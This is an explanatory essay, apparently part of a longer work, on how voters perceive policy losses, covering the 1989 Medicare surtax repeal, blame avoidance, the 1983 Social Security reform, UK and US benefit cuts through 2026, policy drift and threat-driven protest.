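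Nobody had taken nursing home cover away from older people, so its absence was a forgone gain relative to what they had before, though a loss relative to what they expected, as in Kőszegi and Rabin's model. Complaining about it may also have been partly a respectable way to object to the surtax. Flynn thinks that older people would not have minded the missing benefit without the surtax, or the surtax if they had been given nursing home cover, but Congress never tested either possibility.

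### Why few people defended the new benefits

Loss aversion should have worked in the Act's favor once it was in force. From January 1989 every Medicare patient had unlimited hospital coverage, and repeal would take it away. The 60 percent who owed no surtax would gain little from repeal beyond $4 a month. On the eve of repeal, McCain warned of an enormous backlash when these people found out what they had lost. Yet Representative Bill Gradison, one of the Act's original sponsors, said his colleagues saw no risk in voting for repeal because nobody was asking them to keep the benefits. Waxman wrote that the people who gained most from the Act either did not realize it or said nothing.

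Their silence suggests that the new benefits had not yet become part of their reference point. Fewer than roughly 500,000 of Medicare's 33 million beneficiaries spent more than 60 days in a hospital each year, so very few had used the unlimited hospital coverage before it ended. The drug benefit was still more than a year away, and people may have regarded it as a promise rather than something they owned. The Affordable Care Act also took years to win majority support, but people had been using its main benefits for about three years when Republicans nearly repealed it in 2017.

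Poorer retirees were the most likely to complain about Social Security in Campbell's study, but they did not speak up for the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act, even though they stood to gain the most from it. Retirees notice at once if their monthly Social Security check shrinks, but they get no such regular reminder of insurance against a very long hospital stay.

The groups that might have rallied poorer older people behind the Act were also in a weak position. AARP supported the Act, but its 30 million members were richer and better educated than other older people, and the cost fell largely on people like them. The National Committee could tell its members exactly what they would pay, while the Act's supporters had to persuade people with less money and less interest in politics to defend a benefit that most of them would never need.

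## How governments impose losses without being blamed

The retirees who fought the Medicare surtax knew roughly what it would cost and which politicians had voted for it. Voters usually know much less about the size of a benefit cut or who is responsible for it. Governments in many rich countries have reduced pensions, sickness pay and health coverage and stayed in office. If voters feel losses as strongly as prospect theory implies, they must often fail to notice a cut, blame someone else for it, or accept it as necessary.

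### What voters need to see before they can blame anyone

In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argues that whether members of Congress dare to vote for policies that cost their constituents money depends on traceability. This is how easily citizens can connect a harm to a government decision and to the politician who backed it. A harm is traceable when citizens perceive an effect, can identify a government action that caused it, and can see that their own legislator contributed to that action. A politician who can prevent any one of these conditions is fairly safe from blame.

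If Congress votes in December to cut a retiree's pension from $1,000 to $900 and the smaller check arrives in January, she can trace the loss to her representative's vote. If Congress instead orders an agency to find savings and the agency changes a formula eight years later, she may notice the smaller check without ever learning about the vote.

According to *R. Douglas Arnold* (2010), a blogger's reading notes on Arnold's book, people are more likely to notice a loss that is large, comes early, and falls on their own group or people near them. Arnold also stressed the role of an instigator, such as an election challenger or an interest group, who tells voters what they have lost and who took it. In 1989 the National Committee's mailings told voters this, though not very accurately.

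Two New Deal job programs offer a rare test of traceability with real votes. The Works Progress Administration hired and paid workers directly, and it increased support for the Democratic Party. The Public Works Administration paid private firms to employ people, and it had no discernible effect on voting. But this comparison concerns credit for a benefit, and voters may assign blame for a loss differently. *The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives*, a preprint, notes that researchers have seldom tested Arnold's claim directly.

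### How politicians avoid blame

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians try to escape punishment for imposing losses because blame hurts them more than credit helps them. He based this on voters' greater sensitivity to losses than to gains, which implies that a reform that takes as much as it gives will bring a government more resentment than gratitude. He described eight strategies for avoiding blame, which the table applies to a government whose pension fund is running short.

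| Strategy | What the government or legislator might do |
|---|---|
| Limit the agenda | Keep the cut from coming to a vote |
| Redefine the issue | Present the cut as a rescue of the pension fund |
| Throw good money after bad | Borrow to keep paying full pensions |
| Pass the buck | Leave the decision to a commission or an agency |
| Find a scapegoat | Blame the previous government for the shortfall |
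| Jump on the bandwagon | Turn against the cut once it proves unpopular |
| Circle the wagons | Get all parties to back the cut, so that none can attack it |
| "Stop me before I kill again" | Adopt an automatic rule that takes the choice out of politicians' hands |

Many members of Congress jumped on the bandwagon in 1989, when they voted to repeal a Medicare law they had supported the year before.

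Paul Pierson's *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) compares how Ronald Reagan's administration and Margaret Thatcher's government in Britain cut welfare programs. Pierson identified three tactics. Obfuscation means hiding, spreading out or postponing the harm. Division means cutting benefits for some recipients and sparing others, so that they do not fight the cuts together. Compensation means giving something to those who could resist most effectively. A review from the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, rejected Pierson's view of Reagan's and Thatcher's aims but called his account of their tactics generally accurate.

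### The 1983 Social Security reform

Reagan's proposal to cut early retirement benefits in 1981 met all of Arnold's conditions. It would have taken effect within months, it came from a named administration, and members of Congress would have had to vote on it. After it collapsed, Reagan and congressional leaders passed the buck to a bipartisan commission under the economist Alan Greenspan. Reagan and the Democratic Speaker of the House, Tip O'Neill, then circled the wagons by both endorsing the resulting compromise.

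Some parts of the 1983 Social Security amendments took effect quickly. Congress delayed that year's 3.5 percent cost-of-living increase by six months, from July to January. A retiree on $1,000 a month went without about $210, but her check never got smaller. In the fairness surveys, people forgave this kind of loss more easily than a pay cut. Congress also began to tax up to half the benefits of higher-income retirees but not those of other retirees, a strategy Pierson calls division.

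The commission could not agree on how to close the rest of the long-term gap. The House voted 228 to 202 to raise the age for a full pension from 65 to 67. People could still retire at 62, but with a larger reduction in their pension. The table shows how the change affected someone who retires at 65 and would have received $1,000 a month under the old rules.

| Year of birth | Age in 1983 | Age for a full pension | Monthly pension at 65 |
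|---|---|---|---|
| 1937 | 46 | 65 | $1,000 |
| 1938 | 45 | 65 and 2 months | $989 |
| 1943 | 40 | 66 | $933 |
| 1960 | 23 | 67 | $867 |

This was a 13 percent cut for the youngest workers, larger than the one in the retiree's imaginary letter from the legislature. Yet none of the conditions for traceability was met. The effect was hard to perceive because nobody's existing check fell and each affected birth year lost at most about $11 a month compared with the one before. The first people affected turned 62 in 2000, 17 years after the vote, when Reagan and most of the members who had voted were out of office. Congress also partly compensated workers by gradually raising the bonus for people who postpone their pensions past the full retirement age.

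Delay helped the government avoid blame, but it also reduced the loss. A worker who learns at 23 that she will get a full pension at 67 has four decades to save or plan a longer career, so she loses less than someone who learns it at 64. This may partly explain the low level of protest, as may the reform's success in keeping Social Security solvent.

Delay does not always work, either. In 1995 the British Parliament decided to raise women's pension age from 60 to 65, beginning in 2010, and in 2011 it sped up the change. Many women born in the 1950s said that nobody had told them, and in 2015 some founded a national campaign for compensation. Legislators in both Britain and the United States acted long before the loss arrived, but the gap between what people expected and what they got was much larger in Britain, where some women lost up to six years of pension, compared with at most two under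 the American reform.

### Whether voters punish governments for cuts

If governments need to avoid blame, those that cut welfare openly should lose votes. Klaus Armingeon and Nathalie Giger tested this in *Conditional Punishment* (2008), using elections in 18 established democracies from 1980 to 2003, and found no strong, systematic punishment for cutting benefits. Governments were more likely to lose votes when the cuts became a campaign issue, which fits Arnold's view that someone must connect the cuts to the government for voters.

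*The Electoral Consequences of Welfare State Retrenchment* (2011), by Giger and Moira Nelson, covers 18 countries over about three decades. Most parties did not lose votes after making welfare cuts, and liberal and religious parties tended to gain votes. A party can claim credit for cuts with voters who pay for benefits they do not expect to use, or who think benefits are too generous.

Gijs Schumacher, Barbara Vis and Kees van Kersbergen (2013) argued that the average electoral effect of welfare cuts hides differences between parties. They sorted parties by "welfare image", whether voters associate a party with defending the welfare state, and studied elections in 14 countries between 1970 and 2002. Parties with a positive image, such as social democrats, generally lost support after cutting benefits, while most parties with a negative image did not. This may be because voters feel betrayed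 by a party that promised to protect them, or because those who care most about benefits never voted for the other parties. These results conflict with the claim that voters punish any party that imposes losses on them.

All three studies make voters look more forgiving than they are, because governments drop the cuts that seem likely to cause outrage. Suppose a government considers ten cuts. Four would each reduce its vote share by 6 percentage points, and six would have no effect. If it makes only those six, a researcher will find an average penalty of zero, although the average for all ten would have been 2.4 points. Data on enacted cuts leave out Reagan's 1981 plan because Congress never passed it.

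### Austerity and votes for outsiders

Voters may also respond to cuts by abandoning the established parties. Thiemo Fetzer's *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019) examines the British welfare cuts that began in 2010. The estimated loss per working-age adult ranged from £177 a year in the City of London to £914 in Blackpool, a poor seaside town. Fetzer compared how votes changed after 2010 in places with larger losses and places with smaller ones, and followed the same individuals over time in a large survey.

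In the working-paper version, Fetzer estimated that the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which campaigned to leave the European Union, did 3.6 points better in the 2014 European elections in districts with an average loss from the cuts than in those with little exposure to them. The gap was 11.6 points in the last local elections before the 2016 referendum. Because UKIP support and votes to leave were closely linked, he concluded that Leave's 51.9 percent share could have been at least 6 points lower without the cuts.

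The evidence that cuts increased UKIP support is stronger than the evidence for this last step, which assumes that people who moved to UKIP because of austerity would otherwise have voted to remain. Areas with many benefit claimants had also been losing industry for decades. Fetzer can control for lasting differences between places more easily than for old grievances that grew stronger after 2010. The survey helps with this problem because it shows individual households becoming more dissatisfied after a particular cut affected them.

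The Conservatives led the government that made the cuts, yet they won a majority in 2015, while their junior partners, the Liberal Democrats, fell from 57 seats to 8. Claimants who turned to UKIP were voting against the European Union, which had not cut their benefits. Fetzer's findings suggest that people can feel a loss strongly and act on it without tracing it to the decision that caused it.

Ricardo Duque Gabriel, Mathias Klein and Ana Sofia Pessoa found a similar pattern in *The Political Costs of Austerity*, which covers more than 200 elections in European regions. Regional spending often falls because the local economy is weak, which can itself affect how people vote. To isolate the effect of spending cuts, they used national cuts that governments made to reduce deficits and how strongly each region's spending usually follows national spending. A 1 percent cut in regional public spending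 raised the vote share of extreme parties by about 3 percentage points and lowered turnout.

By contrast, Alberto Alesina, Dorian Carloni and Giampaolo Lecce found no evidence that voters systematically removed governments that reduced deficits quickly. Both findings can be true, since one concerns whether a government survives and the other how well extreme parties do. A government can stay in power while its opponents splinter. Alesina and colleagues acknowledged that strong governments may be the most willing to cut deficits.

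### The UK winter fuel payment

On July 29, 2024, less than four weeks after Labour won the general election, the finance minister, Rachel Reeves, announced that most pensioners in England and Wales, about 10 million people, would lose their winter fuel payment. The payment was £200 a year for most pensioner households and £300 for those with someone aged 80 or over. From that winter, only people on low-income benefits would get it. The government expected to save about £1.4 billion in the first year.

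Reeves made the cut early in the parliament and blamed a hole in the budget left by the Conservatives, an example of finding a scapegoat. But the cut was otherwise easy to trace to the government. The payment had its own name and normally arrived once a year as a lump sum, so people would notice when it did not come. Reeves announced the decision in person, and in September Labour members of Parliament voted it through by 348 to 228.

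Ministers pointed out that the state pension would rise by more than £400 in April 2025, which exceeded the lost Winter Fuel Payment for most households, but this did little to calm people. The pension rises every year under a rule both main parties had promised to keep, so pensioners were probably already counting on the increase and saw the lost payment as a separate loss. Inflation had been reducing what the payment could buy for more than a decade, with far less protest.

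In May 2025 Labour lost about two-thirds of the council seats it was defending in England and lost a parliamentary by-election to the right-wing party Reform UK by six votes. Three weeks later Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced a retreat. In June Reeves restored the payment for the roughly 9 million pensioners with incomes of up to £35,000, which reduced the expected saving to about £450 million a year. Labour had other troubles that spring, so the elections do not show how many votes it lost because of the cut, but the retreat suggests ministers thought it had lost too many. The cut took at most £300 a year from a household, while the American reform of 1983 will eventually reduce pensions by 13 percent for people who retire at 65.

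### The Medicaid cuts of 2025 and the 2026 elections

On July 4, 2025, President Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which cut taxes and reduced spending on health care and food assistance. KFF's *Health Provisions in the 2025 Federal Budget Reconciliation Law* gives the Congressional Budget Office's estimate that the law will reduce federal health spending by more than $1 trillion and leave 10 million more people uninsured. The table shows when the law's main Medicaid changes begin. The congressional elections were on November 3, 2026.

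| Start | Change |
|---|---|
| July 4, 2025 | States may not add or raise the taxes on hospitals and other providers that help pay for Medicaid |
| October 1, 2026 | Fewer groups of immigrants qualify |
| January 1, 2027 | Many adults must show 80 hours a month of work, volunteering or similar activity, and prove they qualify twice a year instead of once |
| From October 2027 | States that expanded Medicaid must begin to lower their provider taxes |
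| October 1, 2028 | Some adults above the poverty line must pay part of the cost of their care |

Most of what enrollees would notice therefore came after the vote, while new tax deductions for tips and overtime already applied to 2025 incomes. Mother Jones' *Looming Medicaid Cuts Could End in Disaster* (2026) calls the timing of the work rules intentional. The drafting history is less clear about intent. An early House version set the start at January 2029, also after an election, and Republicans who wanted faster savings moved it up. States also needed time to prepare, and several warned that even January 2027 was too soon.

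The law fits Pierson's account in other ways. The work rules apply mainly to adults who gained Medicaid under the Affordable Care Act and exempt people over 64, parents of children under 14 and those judged too ill to work. Congress also created a $50 billion fund for rural health care, which reduced the losses of hospitals that could have lobbied against the cuts.

But Republicans openly campaigned on their changes to Medicaid as an achievement, according to CBS News' *Democrats' election rout is poised to dramatically reorder federal health policy*. KFF's *Public Views “Big Beautiful Bill” Unfavorably by Nearly a 2-1 Margin* reported in June 2025 that 64 percent of the public disliked the bill, but that Medicaid work requirements were popular until people heard arguments against them.

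Most adults knew little about Medicaid work requirements. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,038 adults for the National Alliance on Mental Illness (NAMI) that July, and 30 percent said they were familiar with the requirements. When the question used the official term, "community engagement requirements", about 80 percent were unfamiliar with them (NAMI, 2026). TechTarget's *80% of adults unfamiliar with Medicaid work requirements* reports that only 18 percent correctly gave January 2027 as the start date. These figures cover all adults, so voters or people on Medicaid may have known more.

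Republicans still lost badly, with Democrats winning at least 237 of the 435 House seats and 54 of the 100 in the Senate. Most analyses rank prices as the main factor. Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026) describes a poll of about 100,000 voters in which about nine in ten called the cost of living a crucial or major factor. CBS News (2026) also cites discontent over tariffs, immigration enforcement and the war with Iran.

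Health care still mattered, but mostly as one of those costs. KFF president Drew Altman made this argument before the vote in *A Guide to the Role of Health in the Midterms* (2026). KFF's *New Midterm Polling Analyses Capture the Role of Health Costs and Abortion* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of voters in battleground states who were "very concerned" about health costs chose the Democratic Senate candidate. In 2024, the voters most worried about health costs preferred Trump by 10 points. In both years these voters turned against the party in the White House, and they didn't need to know anything about Medicaid law to do so.

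*Runaway Healthcare Costs Came Back To Haunt GOP During Midterms*, from the Daily Caller News Foundation, cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters said Trump's policies had made it harder for Americans to get the coverage they need. Of those voters, 88 percent voted for Democrats. This is not clear evidence that they were punishing Republicans for the Medicaid cuts. People who already disliked Trump were more likely to give that answer. The larger insurance subsidies had also expired ten months earlier, and so many of the voters were thinking of a different, more visible loss.

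Traceability was clearest in California's 22nd District, where 62 percent of residents are on Medicaid. The Republican incumbent, David Valadao, had said he would not make significant cuts to the program, then voted for the bill. His opponent, Randy Villegas, attacked him for it in a debate, playing the role Arnold calls the instigator. KVPR's *House District 22 flips for Democrat Randy Villegas* (2026) reported that Villegas had 66.4 percent of the vote in an early count. In *How Medicaid affected one California House race* (Fortiér, 2026), a voter who relies on Medicaid for wheelchair repairs said the program had decided his vote.

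Delay did not protect Valadao from blame, though it is hard to say how much Medicaid contributed to his defeat. The state had redrawn his district to favor Democrats, and political scientist Jeffrey Cummins also pointed to inflation and Trump's unpopularity. A better test would compare the election results of Republicans who voted for the bill in districts with many and few Medicaid enrollees, after allowing for how each district would have swung anyway.

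Ten days after the election, the administration told states they could wait until July 2027 before denying anyone coverage under the work rules. Boston 25 News' *US gives states another 6 months before they have to remove people* attributes the decision to states' difficulties preparing, and notes that the delay also gives the new Congress time to change the rules. Trump can still veto a repeal.

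Many people who lose Medicaid under the new work requirements may not connect the loss to Congress. Nebraska began enforcing the requirements in May 2026, and the Los Angeles Times' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026) reports that in early renewals the state ended coverage for 533 people. The state found that 43 of them had not met the work requirement. The other 490 had not sent in the information it asked for, and some of them may have been working. Arkansas removed 18,000 people under a similar rule in 2018, and Marketplace's *Medicaid work requirements are coming. How are states getting the word out?* (2026) says most were still eligible but did not know about the rule or had trouble with the paperwork. Someone who loses coverage this way gets a notice from a state office about a missing form, and may well blame the office or herself.

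## Losses that come from leaving a policy alone

Congress had to vote for new rules before anyone could lose Medicaid over a missing form, but a program can also protect people less each year without any vote. Policy drift is a shift in a policy's effects that happens because circumstances change but its rules don't. The people affected see drift as a loss if their reference point is what the program used to do for them, but only as a forgone gain if it is the text of the law.

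### How protection shrinks while the rules stay the same

*Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker 2004) responded to Pierson's finding that American social programs had survived the Reagan years largely intact. Hacker agreed that most of the rules had survived, but argued that the risks the programs were meant to cover had grown. Divorce and single parenthood had become more common, more jobs were part-time or temporary, and medical costs had risen much faster than the typical wage.

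Health insurance is his clearest example. The government subsidized insurance at work through the tax system but let employers decide whether to offer it. Although no legislator voted to take coverage away, the share of workers insured by their own employer fell from 66 to 54 percent between 1979 and 1998, and from almost 42 to just over 26 percent among the lowest-paid fifth.

Employers helped some of this drift along. In 1974 Congress passed a law on workplace benefits that exempted health plans from state regulation if the employer paid the claims itself. Hardly anyone noticed the clause at the time, but many companies then set up such plans. To keep the exemption, they only had to stop Congress from revising the clause, which they did fairly easily.

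Opponents of a program may prefer blocking updates to repealing it because blocking is easier. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so 41 senators can stop an update, whereas repeal usually has to pass both houses and get the president's signature. Repeal also leaves a recorded vote that voters can hold against legislators, and people tend to judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action. Hacker describes four ways policies change, depending on how hard it is to pass a new law and how much freedom the existing law gives the people who carry it out.

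| Way of changing a policy | Passing a new law is | Bending the old one is | Hacker's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Hard | Hard | Existing programs cover less of the risk people face |
| Conversion | Hard | Easy | Employers restructure the benefits that tax breaks subsidize |
| Layering | Easier | Hard | Congress adds tax breaks for private retirement accounts |
| Revision | Easier | Easy | Congress overhauls welfare in 1996 |

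One objection is that failing to expand a program isn't the same as cutting it. Hacker grants that programs need not adjust to every new risk and that some drift is accidental. He considers drift deliberate when opponents blocked a proposed update, as they did with President Bill Clinton's health plan in the 1990s. That is a reasonable way to identify intent, but it does not show that the public felt a loss when the plan failed.

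### What inflation has taken from the minimum wage

The federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since July 2009. Fortune (2026) reports that Congress has never left it alone for so long since creating it in 1938. Consumer prices rose 50.2 percent between January 2010 and January 2026, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes minimum wages. That gives two ways to measure the damage:

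$7.25 ÷ 1.502 = $4.83, what the wage is now worth in 2010 prices

$7.25 × 1.502 = $10.89, what the wage would have to be to buy as much as it did in 2010

The wage has therefore lost a third of its value. The Economic Policy Institute, which wants a higher minimum, puts the loss since 2009 at 30 percent, so the two sides largely agree on its size. Someone who works 2,080 hours a year at $7.25 earns $15,080, about $7,600 less than they would need to match the buying power of the 2010 wage.

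A bill to cut the minimum wage to $4.83 would have caused an uproar. Inflation reduced its purchasing power to that level at an average of 2.6 percent a year, or about 18 cents an hour in the first year. According to prospect theory, splitting a loss into small steps should make it feel worse. The value function is steepest near the reference point, so 16 equal losses, felt one at a time, would weigh about 40 percent more than a single loss of the same total (16^0.12 ≈ 1.4). If workers stayed quiet, one likely reason is that they did not experience each step as a loss.

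### Why people count in dollars

Money illusion is the tendency to think about money in dollar amounts instead of what the dollars will buy. Shafir, Diamond and Tversky studied it with survey questions in *Money Illusion* (1997). In one question, three men each buy a house for $200,000 and sell it a year later. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures.

| Seller | Prices in general | Sale price | Change in dollars | Change in buying power |
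|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Fell 25% | $154,000 | −23% | +2.7% |
| Ben | Did not change | $198,000 | −1% | −1.0% |
| Carl | Rose 25% | $246,000 | +23% | −1.6% |

Adam did best and Carl did worst, but respondents tended to rank them the other way around. Shafir and colleagues argue that people think in terms of both dollars and buying power, and that the dollar figure biases their judgment. The same bias may explain why most respondents in the fairness surveys accepted a raise smaller than inflation.

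The reference point for a worker earning $7.25 an hour is probably that wage. Her pay has not fallen below it, so she has no pay cut to resent. She may still be angry about the price of groceries, as many voters were in 2026, but she is more likely to blame the president or the shops than to blame Congress for leaving the minimum wage unchanged.

### The tax on Social Security benefits

In 1981 the Senate voted 98 to 0 for a resolution against taxing Social Security benefits, saying a tax would amount to a benefit cut. The 1983 reform taxed them anyway, but only above certain incomes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2020), a retiree adds half her benefits to her other income. If the total is more than $25,000, or $32,000 for a couple, up to half her benefits become taxable. In 1993 Congress added higher thresholds of $34,000 and $44,000, above which up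 to 85 percent becomes taxable.

Congress never tied any of these thresholds to prices or wages, although the benefits themselves rise with prices every year. Suppose a single retiree has $15,000 of other income and $10,000 in benefits. Her total for the test is $20,000, so she owes no tax on her benefits. If prices double and both parts of her income double with them, she can buy exactly what she could before, but her total is now $40,000. Under the formula, $9,600 of her $20,000 in benefits is taxable:

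0.85 × ($40,000 − $34,000) + $4,500 = $9,600

At a 12 percent tax rate, she owes $1,152. The table shows how many people have crossed the thresholds. Some figures are for individual beneficiaries and others are for families, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Year | Share affected by the tax | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Under 10% | Beneficiaries | Social Security Administration |
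| 1998 | 26% | Beneficiaries | Congressional Research Service |
| 2005 | 39% | Beneficiaries | Congressional Research Service |
| 2014 | 49% | Beneficiaries | Congressional Research Service |
| 2025 | 57% (projected in 2015) | Families | Social Security Administration |

The first and last figures come from the Social Security Administration's *Income Taxes on Social Security Benefits*, which projected that the share would level off at about 58 percent.

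The Medicare surtax of 1988 would have reached about 40 percent of beneficiaries, and older people forced Congress to repeal it within 17 months. The tax on Social Security benefits now reaches more people, but its spread produced no comparable revolt. The Congressional Research Service projected that those who owed it for 2020 would pay an average of about $3,200 per tax return. After adjusting for inflation, that is roughly what a couple would have paid in 1989 if both had owed the maximum surtax of $800.

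Timing probably explains much of the difference. The surtax was new, and everyone who owed it would have received the bill in the same spring. Retirees cross the benefit thresholds one at a time, often in a year when their income rises, and the extra tax is one line on a return that changes for many reasons. Recent retirees may never have received untaxed benefits. The surtax also had well-organized opponents, many of whom already had the coverage it paid for.

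The tax on Social Security benefits has drawn some opposition. Members of Congress have regularly proposed changing it, and Donald Trump promised in 2024 to end it. The 2025 budget law left the thresholds alone but gave people aged 65 and over an extra deduction of up to $6,000 through 2028, so the share of beneficiaries who owed the tax for 2025 was probably lower than projected.

### How a slow erosion became a grievance

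Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, followed American labor law, health care, welfare and disability insurance from the mid-twentieth century on. In each case drift eventually mobilized people. Groups that had grown up around the old policy looked for new ways to survive, and new groups formed to represent people it no longer served.

Ordinary voters seldom started the process. To be angry about drift, a voter has to accept a claim about what would have happened if the government had updated the policy, which is harder to picture than a smaller check. Activists and politicians had to make that claim. They usually turned to states, courts or agencies because opponents could block changes in Congress.

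The Fight for $15, a campaign for a $15 minimum wage and union rights, grew out of the drift in labor law. The main federal law on unions dates from 1935, and Congress last revised it in 1959. Unions represented about a third of private-sector workers in the 1940s but only 6.4 percent by 2018. The Service Employees International Union adapted by organizing and funding the campaign, whose participants were mostly nonunion workers.

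Several things made the campaign easier to join than a complaint about inflation. Its demand was a single round number that people could understand without a price index. Its strikes and street protests targeted employers, who could be found and embarrassed, instead of a bill that had never come to a vote. Workers also had the support of a union's money and staff.

State ballot measures made it even easier to act, since voters only had to mark a box. Civic Media's *The Minimum Wage* (2026), a page that argues for an increase, counts 32 measures to raise state minimum wages between 1996 and 2024 and reports that voters approved almost all of them. These votes, along with state and city laws, have raised the minimum wage that most workers face. The Cato Institute calculates that the average minimum wage where working-age Americans live rose from $7.45 in 2010 to $12.13 in 2026, an increase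 of about 8 percent after inflation. Only 20 states still use the federal minimum of $7.25, and 1 percent of workers earned that or less in 2024.

So Washington is quiet partly because the loss no longer falls on most low-paid workers, not only because the erosion goes unnoticed. But those 20 states have 37.5 percent of the working-age population, and the federal minimum wage that applies there is still losing value.

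The campaigns also fit poorly with the idea that people fight hardest to recover what they have lost. Even now, a minimum wage of $10.89 would restore its 2010 purchasing power. The Fight for $15 asked for much more than that, and the ballot measures offered voters a raise. The wage's declining value may have made low pay harder to defend, but organizers won support for a gain.

We do not know how often drift provokes this kind of response. Galvin and Hacker chose four important, well-studied cases, where a reaction is most likely. They also looked briefly at a milder case, in housing policy, and found weaker effects. Reactions can also take decades. Congress created Medicare and Medicaid in 1965 and did not pass another large expansion of coverage until 2010.

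### The health insurance subsidies that expired in 2025

The end of the larger health insurance subsidies helps distinguish losses caused by inaction from losses that are hard to see. In 2021 Congress increased the subsidies for people who buy insurance under the Affordable Care Act, and in 2022 it extended the increase through the end of 2025. After that, the subsidies would shrink without a vote, just as the minimum wage had lost value without one. This was not drift in the strict sense, because the law set the expiry date.

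Unlike the loss from inflation, this loss had a specific date and dollar amount. KFF estimated that the average subsidized customer would pay $1,904 for the same plan in 2026, up from $888 in 2025. That increase of about $1,000 a year is far smaller than the $7,600 that inflation has taken from a full-time minimum-wage worker, but it would take effect all at once, in the January premium bill.

The reaction was much stronger than anything the federal minimum wage has produced in recent years. Senate Democrats refused to fund the government unless the subsidies were extended, and the resulting shutdown lasted from October 1 to November 12, 2025, longer than any before it. Most of the public, including many Republicans, also wanted the subsidies extended.

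The shutdown ended with only the promise of a Senate vote on extending the subsidies. On December 11 a three-year extension won 51 votes to 48, nine short of the 60 it needed, and a Republican alternative that would have put money into health savings accounts also failed. The subsidies lapsed on December 31. In January 2026 the House passed a three-year extension by 230 to 196, with 17 Republicans in favor, but the Senate did not pass it.

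A visible loss can therefore cause a national fight even when it comes from inaction. This suggests that the minimum wage and the benefits tax draw little attention more because their losses are slow than because no one votes on them. Democratic leaders, not the public, started this fight. They chose the issue partly because it divided Republicans, and much of the public was unaware of the deadline. The expiry date gave them a deadline to organize around, which inflation does not provide. Under Senate rules, though, 48 votes were still enough to let the subsidies end.

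## Threat as a cause of protest

Party leaders in Congress started the fight over the expiring insurance subsidies, but many protests begin outside party politics. Sociologists have long asked whether threats are more likely than opportunities to lead people to protest. One proposed an answer in 1978, a year before Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory.

### Tilly's hypothesis

Tilly (1978), in *From Mobilization to Revolution*, put threats and opportunities on one scale. It runs from −1, the complete destruction of a group's interests, through 0, no change, to +1, their complete realization. The amount of threat or opportunity is then

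probability of the change × size of the change

If a village sees a 50 percent chance of losing 40 percent of what it cares about, it faces a threat of 0.2. Another village with the same chance of an equally large gain from acting has an opportunity of 0.2. In the simplest version of the model, both villages act to the same extent.

Tilly thought it more plausible that a village would do more in response to a threat than to a comparable opportunity, partly because it has less to reorganize. European peasants could use their everyday contacts to chase away a tax collector, but they had much more trouble sending a delegation to the capital to ask for lower taxes. He also thought groups inflate the value of what they have when somebody tries to take it, so losing common land counts for more than gaining the same amount. Finally, people tend to read a threat to one interest as a sign of threats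 to others, and are less likely to generalize from an opportunity.

Only the point about common land depends on loss aversion. The other two would make threats more mobilizing even if people weighed losses and gains equally (λ = 1). The point about reorganizing may also help explain why, in field experiments, letters and phone calls warning of a threat had so little advantage over those about a possible gain. NARAL and the environmental group wrote the letters, hired the callers and chose the action, so supporters had no more organizing to do for a gain than for a loss.

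Tilly called these ideas hypotheses. He expected the gap between threat and opportunity to widen over time, and he thought it made every political system deeply conservative, because groups with power resist losing it more than they seek to extend it. He also disagreed with Davies's J-curve. He thought that only groups that are already highly mobilized respond quickly to a decline, and that they respond to a specific opponent whose claims would violate their established rights, not to deprivation in general.

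### Opportunity theory and the return of threat

In the 1980s and 1990s, most researchers in Tilly's tradition studied opportunity rather than threat. They reasoned that hardship is too common to explain why people protest in one year and not another, so they looked for changes that made protest more likely to succeed, such as divisions among leaders, new access to government, shifting electoral alignments, powerful allies or less repression. For example, Sidney Tarrow's *Power in Movement* (2011) quotes a description of how liberalization in the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev in the late 1980s set off a surge of organized political activity outside the state. Soviet citizens had lived through much harsher times without organizing on that scale.

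Interest in threats revived in the late 1990s. In the journal *Mobilization* (1998), David Snow and colleagues argued that movements emerge when something disrupts, or threatens to disrupt, the daily routines and expectations that people take for granted. They drew on prospect theory to argue that groups facing losses have more reason to act than groups that might gain. In this account, ordinary life is the reference point against which people judge losses. A factory closure disrupts a whole town's routines in a week, while the slow erosion of the minimum wage barely changes anyone's day. The theory therefore predicts the lack of protest that usually accompanies slow losses, though it does not specify how much disruption is needed for a movement to emerge.

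Goldstone and Tilly (2001), in *Threat (and Opportunity)*, described how black activists in South Africa faced both opportunity and threat during the 1980s. They had growing international support, legal trade unions and more access to education and jobs. At the same time, local councils raised rents and evicted people who could not pay, the police watched activists more closely, and in July 1985 the government declared a state of emergency. By then, activists had brought 575 organizations together in the United Democratic Front. The government detained thousands of people without trial, yet black mobilization accelerated. The case shows that people can mobilize under severe threat, but because activists also had new opportunities, it is impossible to tell how much the threat contributed.

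### Almeida's four threats

Almeida (2019), in *The Role of Threat in Collective Action*, sorted the threats that researchers had studied into four kinds.

| Threat | What gets worse | Example of a response |
|---|---|---|
| Economic trouble | Jobs, land, prices, public services | Argentina's movement of unemployed workers around 2000 |
| Environmental and health harm | Physical safety and health | Local campaigns against waste dumps, mines and lead poisoning |
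| Erosion of rights | Votes and legal protections | Marches of up to a reported 400,000 people after the 2009 coup in Honduras |
| Repression | Freedom and personal safety | Black Lives Matter, which had a reported 37 US chapters by late 2016 |

Almeida's account of rights resembles the theory of reference points. He expects resistance when people have had a right long enough to get used to it, which may be why canceled and fraudulent elections so often lead to protests.

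The scheme is broad enough to cover almost any protest. Almeida's examples include Occupy Wall Street, which wanted the government to reduce inequality, and many campaigns against long-standing pollution. Police violence against black Americans also predated Black Lives Matter. Some of these protesters wanted to end an existing harm, which is a gain if the reference point is the present. To test whether threats produce more protest than opportunities, researchers need to classify such cases without looking at whether people protested.

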